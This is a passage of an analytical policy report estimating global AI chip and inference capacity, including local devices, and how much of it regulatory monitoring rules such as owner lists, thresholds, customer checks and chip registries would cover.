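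The token counts that cloud services publish don't include models that people run locally in programs such as Ollama and LM Studio. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a post from Mozilla.ai, a software company that makes tools for running models locally, argues that small models probably do a lot of translation, summarising and data processing this way. A second Mozilla.ai post, *AI Got Expensive. Now What?* (2026), describes more teams returning to local models as cloud prices changed in 2026. Neither post gives a total for local use.

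For a rough sense of how large this use might be, suppose that all 1.1 billion AI-capable phones generate 1,000 tokens a day with a 3-billion-parameter model. About 390 busy H100s could do the same work at 10% utilisation. If five million enthusiasts also run an 8-billion-parameter model for an hour a day at 100 tokens per second, that adds about 1,700 H100s. AI PCs used as in the laptop example add about 300. The total is roughly 2,400 busy H100s, or 12,000 installed H100s if each is busy 20% of the time.

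These assumptions are probably generous for phones, but they leave out photo processing, speech recognition and other work that devices do with smaller models. Even ten times as much use would correspond to 120,000 installed H100s, less than 0.5% of the 26 to 33 million H100e running in data centres in September 2026.

### Theoretical, usable and used capacity

The same corrections give a rough usable figure for each kind of device. The range for phones comes from the sustained speeds of the Galaxy and the iPhone. The lower figure for graphics cards is based on the assumption that the average card is a quarter as fast as an RTX 5090, and the higher one on the assumption that sharing a card among many users multiplies its output by ten.

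| Device | Theoretical H100e | Usable H100e while running | Used, in installed H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-capable phones | 22 million | 0.2–0.4 million | about 2,000 |
| AI PCs | 5 million | 0.2 million | about 1,500 |
| Graphics cards | 16 million | 0.5 million, or up to 5 million if shared | about 8,500 |
| Total | 43 million | about 1 million, or up to 5–6 million | about 12,000 |

The figures in the "used" column are illustrative and could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The usable figures are more reliable because they are based on measured speeds, but the 5 million for shared cards is an upper limit, since many cheaper cards have too little memory for dozens of conversations at once. With one user per device, the world's phones, PCs and gaming cards together provide about as much usable inference capacity as the Abilene campus, and only while all of them are switched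 on and running a model.

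## How much monitoring the largest providers would cover

Phones, PCs and gaming cards provide so little usable inference capacity that a regulator's reach depends almost entirely on the chips in data centres. Coverage measures that reach:

coverage = H100e that a monitoring rule reaches ÷ H100e in the whole stock

A rule covers a chip if it requires someone to report that chip to the regulator. Companies could still report falsely or late, so the figures below are upper limits on what the regulator would know.

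Regulators could monitor a list of the largest chip owners, AI developers or sites, or require a report from everyone with more than a set number of chips. The table shows how much each rule would have covered at the end of 2025, when sellers had delivered about 20 million H100e and about 16 million were running.

| Rule | Who or what it covers | Stock | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest owners | Five hyperscalers | Chips sold | 71% |
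| Largest owners, longer list | The same, plus CoreWeave and SpaceX | Chips sold | 78% |
| Largest developers | Five developers | Chips running | 38% |
| Largest sites | Five known campuses | Chips running | 8–9% |
| Chip threshold | Every owner of 1,000 H100e or more | Chips sold | 92–97% |

Mixing the stock of chips sold with the stock of chips running causes large errors. Dividing the hyperscalers' 14.2 million purchased H100e by the 16 million running would give 89%, and dividing the developers' 6.1 million running H100e by the 20 million sold would give 31%. If all owners take equally long to install chips, the hyperscalers have the same share of running chips as of chips sold, which is 71%, or 11.4 million H100e.

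### The largest owners

The five largest owners, all hyperscalers, held 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, so a rule that covered only them would have missed 5.8 million H100e. That is more than Epoch AI's count of all Nvidia chips worldwide in early 2025, which was about 4 million H100e.

Including CoreWeave and SpaceX's AI division adds another 1.4 million H100e and raises coverage to 78%. Extending the list further adds little coverage. If CoreWeave really was larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined, including all 15 would raise coverage by about four percentage points at most, but would triple the number of companies the regulator has to deal with.

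The 71% estimate for the five hyperscalers may be slightly high, since the published components add up to about 67%. At 67%, monitoring them would miss 6.6 million H100e, and the seven largest owners would hold 74% of the total capacity.

An error in the world total would affect the number of unseen chips more than it would affect coverage. Epoch AI points out that its estimates for different owners share any error in the total, so they tend to be too high or too low together. If every owner had 10% more chips than Epoch AI estimates, coverage would still be 71%, but the number of unseen chips would rise by 10% to 6.4 million H100e.

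Coverage would also depend on how the law defines an owner. A law that applied only to chips a company owns outright could miss Colossus 2, which SpaceX shares with outside investors, and Hyperion, a data centre Meta is planning with similar backing.

### The largest developers

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta's laboratory and SpaceX's AI division used about 6.1 million of the 16 million H100e running, or 38%. Coverage would be 27% if every developer were at the low end of its range and 55% if every one were at the high end. Neither extreme is likely, because errors in the five estimates should partly cancel. Treating the errors as independent gives a range of roughly 33% to 47%, which is a little too narrow because the DeepMind and Meta figures both depend on guesses about how a parent company divides its chips.

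The 38% also leaves out some chips that cloud companies themselves use to serve the developers' models. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that these chips might add up to about 5% of the world total, which would raise coverage to 43%.

This rule will cover more if the leading developers keep growing faster than everyone else. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's computing between them and grow 33% faster than the total each year. After two and a half years, their share has doubled:

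20% × 1.33^2.5 = 41%

After five years the share is over 80%. The estimates for 2026 don't clearly show such a rise yet. Anthropic's expenses suggest 2.0 to 3.3 million H100e in the third quarter, and OpenAI's planned spending would pay for an average of 2.7 to 3.6 million over the year. Together these amounts are between 14% and 27% of the chips running in September, compared with 18% at the end of 2025.

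### The largest sites

At the end of 2025, the Abilene campus, the two Colossus sites and two Amazon campuses used by Anthropic had a combined 1.3 to 1.5 million H100e running. That is 8 to 9% of the world total, so monitoring by site would require a far longer list than monitoring by owner.

Even a long list can miss most of the capacity. The dataset of more than 500 systems that Pilz and colleagues compiled covered only 10–20%. Epoch AI's newer tracker does better because it concentrates on the largest sites. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three*, reported that in July the tracker had more than 60 sites with about 12 million H100e, and that this was roughly 27% of deployed AI computing. Those two numbers probably don't describe the same chips:

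12 million ÷ 27% = 44 million

Sellers had delivered only about 33 million H100e by the end of June. The tracker includes sites under construction, so the 12 million figure probably includes unfinished capacity that the 27% figure excludes.

By December the tracker's estimated coverage had risen to 46%. Part of the increase since July comes from analysts adding sites that already existed, so it isn't evidence that AI computing is becoming more concentrated. A regulator could probably find more sites than Epoch AI has, because it could order utilities and landlords to identify them.

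### Everyone above a threshold

Setting a capacity threshold for monitoring avoids the need to list providers by name. The capacity of known owners gives the minimum coverage at high thresholds, and the estimate of company-owned capacity gives a rough figure for coverage at a low one.

| Threshold for each owner | Owners above it | H100e | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million H100e | Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta | 13.3 million | 67% |
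| 500,000 H100e | The same, plus Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceX | 15.6 million | 78% |
| 100,000 H100e | The same, plus Tesla and an unknown number of others | At least 15.7 million | At least 79% |
| 1,000 H100e | Nearly all cloud companies and many others | 18.4–19.4 million | 92–97% |

The last row assumes that companies outside the AI industry own 3–8% of the chips, that all of these companies are below the threshold, and that nearly all other owners are above it. It also assumes that every country takes part and nobody hides chips.

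A very low threshold would limit how much capacity the regulator could miss. N owners who are each below a threshold of T cannot have more than N × T between them. With a threshold of 16 H100e, even 100,000 owners below the threshold would have at most 1.6 million H100e, or 8% of the stock. But the regulator would have to process reports from a very large number of companies, including many that own only a server or two.

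### From chip coverage to inference coverage

A rule that reaches 71% of the chips doesn't necessarily reach 71% of the inference. Suppose a rule covers a fraction c of the running chips. If the inference share is a among the watched chips and b among the rest, then:

inference coverage = ca ÷ [ca + (1 − c)b]

If half of the hyperscalers' chips run inference and 80% of everyone else's do, 71% chip coverage becomes 60%:

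(0.71 × 0.5) ÷ [(0.71 × 0.5) + (0.29 × 0.8)] = 0.60

With the two inference shares reversed, it becomes 80%. Only the ratio of b to a matters, so a regulator can use the formula without knowing either share exactly.

| b ÷ a | Five developers (38% of chips) | Five hyperscalers (71%) | Seven owners (78%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 83% | 88% |
| 1 | 38% | 71% | 78% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 62% | 70% |
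| 2 | 23% | 55% | 64% |

The developer rule, which would monitor the five best-known AI developers, probably belongs near the bottom of this table. Leading developers use many of their chips for research, so perhaps 30% of their chips serve users, compared with perhaps 60% of everyone else's. The rule would then cover only 23% of the world's AI inference. Across the full ranges for these two shares, coverage could be anywhere from 13% to 38%.

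The capacity that the developer rule misses includes about 1.6 million H100e that Google and Meta used for recommendation and other internal work outside their AI laboratories. A regulator interested only in general-purpose models might leave all of that out of the total, which would raise the rule's coverage to at most 30%.

The hyperscaler rule loses much less coverage when measured by inference instead of chips. Assume that hyperscalers owned all the chips used by OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta's laboratory, although CoreWeave owned some of OpenAI's. The hyperscalers' running chips then included 5.5 million H100e with a 30% inference share and 5.9 million with a 60% share, for an average of about 46%. The average for the remaining owners is about 55%, assuming 20% for SpaceX and 60% for everyone else. The rule would therefore cover 67% of inference, slightly below its 71% coverage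 of chips.

These calculations still measure chips in H100e, which understates the newest systems. At the growth rates that Li found, and if little equipment left service, chips from the latest year make up 78% of agentic inference capacity but only 62% of H100e:

1 − (1 ÷ 4.6) = 78%

1 − (1 ÷ 2.6) = 62%

Recent buyers therefore matter more to a regulator concerned with agents. The effect on coverage is small unless buyers' shares of purchases have changed a lot. If owners outside the five hyperscalers had 29% of the older stock and bought 40% of the latest year's chips, they would have 36% of the H100e and 38% of the agentic capacity. This assumes that both groups bought systems equally good for inference, which nobody has measured.

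### China and smuggled chips

China's refusal to take part would lower the coverage of a worldwide threshold rule, but not the 78% covered by monitoring the seven largest owners, none of which is Chinese. China's official purchases were about 1 million H100e, so any rule without China could cover at most 95% of capacity.

Smuggled chips lower that limit further. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled through 2025, which would lower the limit to 92%. The top of the range, 1.6 million, would lower it to 87%. With the 1,000-H100e threshold and the median smuggling estimate, coverage would be 84–89% instead of 92–97%.

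*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Dividing 660,000 H100e by 450,000 gives about 1.5 H100e per chip, which is plausible for a mix of Hopper and Blackwell chips.

Estimates of China's total share are also fairly consistent across methods. Official purchases and the median smuggling estimate add up to about 8% of the stock, while Epoch AI separately estimates from customs records that China has about 10% of the AI computing sold since 2022. That share may shrink if China depends on its own chips, because Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing as Nvidia in 2026.

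According to the same customs analysis, 72% of the world's AI computing is in the United States. A US law limited to chips on American soil would therefore reach at most that share, even if it covered every small owner. A law covering the seven large American companies wherever they keep their chips would reach about 78%. The territorial law would miss Google's foreign data centres, while the company-based law would miss small American neoclouds.

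### Personal devices

Consumer devices matter to the share covered only if a regulator counts their theoretical speed. The table adds devices to the roughly 30 million H100e running in data centres in September 2026, and assumes that hyperscalers still have 71% of that data-centre capacity.

| What the regulator counts | H100e added | Hyperscalers' coverage |
|---|---|---|
| AI work that people actually do on devices | About 0.01 million | 71% |
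| Usable capacity with one user per device | 1 million | 69% |
| Usable capacity if owners share gaming cards | 5–6 million | 60% |
| Theoretical speed | 43 million | 29% |

The 69% estimate is the most reasonable for ordinary use. The 60% estimate would become more relevant if people began pooling gaming cards into shared services.

### The growth of neoclouds

The hyperscalers' share may have fallen since the end of 2025. If other owners took 30% to 40% of the roughly 22 million H100e delivered since then, monitoring the five hyperscalers would have covered 65% to 70% of the stock in September 2026. Including CoreWeave and SpaceX would probably still add about seven percentage points to that coverage.

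The unseen stock grew much faster than coverage fell:

5.8 million + (30% × 22 million) = 12.4 million

5.8 million + (40% × 22 million) = 14.6 million

A regulator who monitored only hyperscalers would now miss more AI computing capacity than sellers had delivered worldwide by mid-2025. If other owners kept taking 40% of new chips, the share of capacity that this monitoring covers would gradually approach 60%.

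Neoclouds may not keep growing at this pace, because many depend on outside financing. Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, argues that Nvidia is becoming stricter about which of them it supports. Nvidia has $102 billion in commitments to lease cloud and data centre capacity, including $32 billion directly with neoclouds, and it now wants operators to provide their own capital and powered buildings. Tunguz links this to the latest fall in the share of Nvidia's data centre revenue from customers other than hyperscalers. However, the share fell by only about one percentage point, which is too little to attribute to financing.

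A regulator could offset some of the decline by asking hyperscalers to report the chips they rent as well as those they own. The chips Microsoft rents from CoreWeave would then count even if CoreWeave were not on the list.

### Seeing chips and seeing workloads

An owner can report how many chips it has, where they are and who rents them, but it usually doesn't know what its customers run. When SpaceX leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic, the site's owner and chips stayed the same, so an inventory of owners and chips would not have shown that a competitor had taken over the machines.

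For the combined owner and developer rules, the table is based on the assumption that the seven largest owners owned all the chips the five developers used.

| Chips running at the end of 2025 | H100e | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Used by the five developers | 6.1 million | 38% |
| Google's and Meta's other internal work | 1.6 million | 10% |
| Other uses of the seven owners' chips | 4.8 million | 30% |
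| Chips of all other owners | 3.5 million | 22% |

The owners already report 78% of chips. Requiring developers to report too does not raise that share, but it identifies the user of about half of those chips. Google and Meta can describe their own internal work. That leaves 4.8 million H100e that the regulator knows about but whose use is mostly unknown. Microsoft and Amazon use some of this capacity for their own AI work, and cloud customers use much of the rest.

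A provider may know its customer's name without knowing who ultimately uses the machines. A neocloud may know only that it rents a cluster to Microsoft, which may rent the same machines to a business that serves its own customers. Developers also cannot see how people use their openly released models on other companies' chips.

### Customer checks by cloud companies

Several published proposals would rely on the concentration of chips to find out how people use them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government make cloud companies verify their largest AI customers, much as banks verify theirs. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a narrower rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify foreign customers.

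Customer checks could cover much of the 4.8 million H100e with unknown users, but they add little where the owner is also the user, so Google and Meta would need to report their internal work separately. Smaller cloud companies are a larger gap, because if only the seven largest owners had to check customers, a customer could avoid the checks by renting from one of many other companies. Extending the requirement to all cloud companies would close most of that gap within one country, but customers could still rent abroad. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes international cooperation as essential.

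Privacy is the other main objection, since customers put confidential data on rented machines. Heim and colleagues reply that cloud providers can avoid looking at the data. They argue that providers can tell how much computing a job took, and whether it was training or inference, from information they mostly have already, such as how many chips a customer uses and for how long.

Monitoring the largest providers works better for measuring the amount of computing than for identifying its purpose. Since 2024, reinforcement learning has made training harder to distinguish from inference, because generating practice answers looks much like serving users. Inference is also easy to divide among providers. A customer who needs 10,000 H100e to serve a model can rent 1,000 from each of ten companies, and no single company would see a large operation. A regulator could add up the ten reports if they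 all named the same customer, but not if the customer used several shell companies.

### Chip registries

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) suggests an international registry of AI chips. Such a registry would start with the companies that design the chips, and chip design is even more concentrated than chip ownership. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes tracking chip sales and inspecting individual chips, which would keep occasional records of the models they train.

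Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei together account for the large majority of AI computing, according to Epoch AI, so a registry that recorded all their sales would soon cover most of the stock. If the stock grows 2.6-fold a year and the registry records only new chips, its coverage after t years is:

1 − 2.6^(−t)

The registry would cover 62% of installed capacity after one year and 85% after two. If capacity grew only 1.5-fold a year, those figures would be 33% and 56%, so coverage rises much faster when a registry starts during a boom. Without China's participation, the registry would miss Huawei's chips but would still include Nvidia's official sales to Chinese customers.

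A chip's first buyer may not be the one who has it now. Smugglers have mostly obtained chips through server assemblers and smaller cloud companies, whose registry entries could look entirely normal. One response is to use the chips themselves to verify their locations. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, assesses the cost and usefulness of such checks for enforcing export controls.

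In one common proposal, a trusted server sends a chip a message and times its reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than about 1,000 km away. This could show that a chip registered in Singapore is not in Beijing, but not who had rented it or whether it was training a model or answering users.

### Reporting and treaty thresholds

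President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report large computing clusters. The threshold was 10^20 operations per second at a single site:

10^20 ÷ 1,979 trillion = about 50,500 H100e

The order did not specify a precision, and at 16 bits the threshold would equal twice as many H100s. A cluster of 50,500 H100s needs about 74 MW of IT power, fairly close to the 100 MW cut-off for Epoch AI's tracker. The tracker's 46% is therefore a rough guide to how much such a threshold would cover today if every country adopted it.

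That threshold made more sense for training than for inference, because a company could serve users from 20 sites with 40,000 H100e each without having to report any of them. Counting all of an owner's sites together would close this loophole. In the 2025 estimates, an owner-wide threshold of 500,000 H100e already covers 78%.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets a far lower limit. It would require clusters with more than 16 H100e to be monitored. One server with eight B300s has 20 H100e, so a business that owned one would be above the limit. Dell alone has more than 7,500 customers for its AI equipment.

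Such a low threshold could reach nearly all data centre inference in the countries that joined. It would also raise the question of how to treat gaming cards, which a registry of data centre chips would not include. About 37 RTX 5090s have a theoretical speed of 16 H100e and would have cost roughly $90,000 in 2025.
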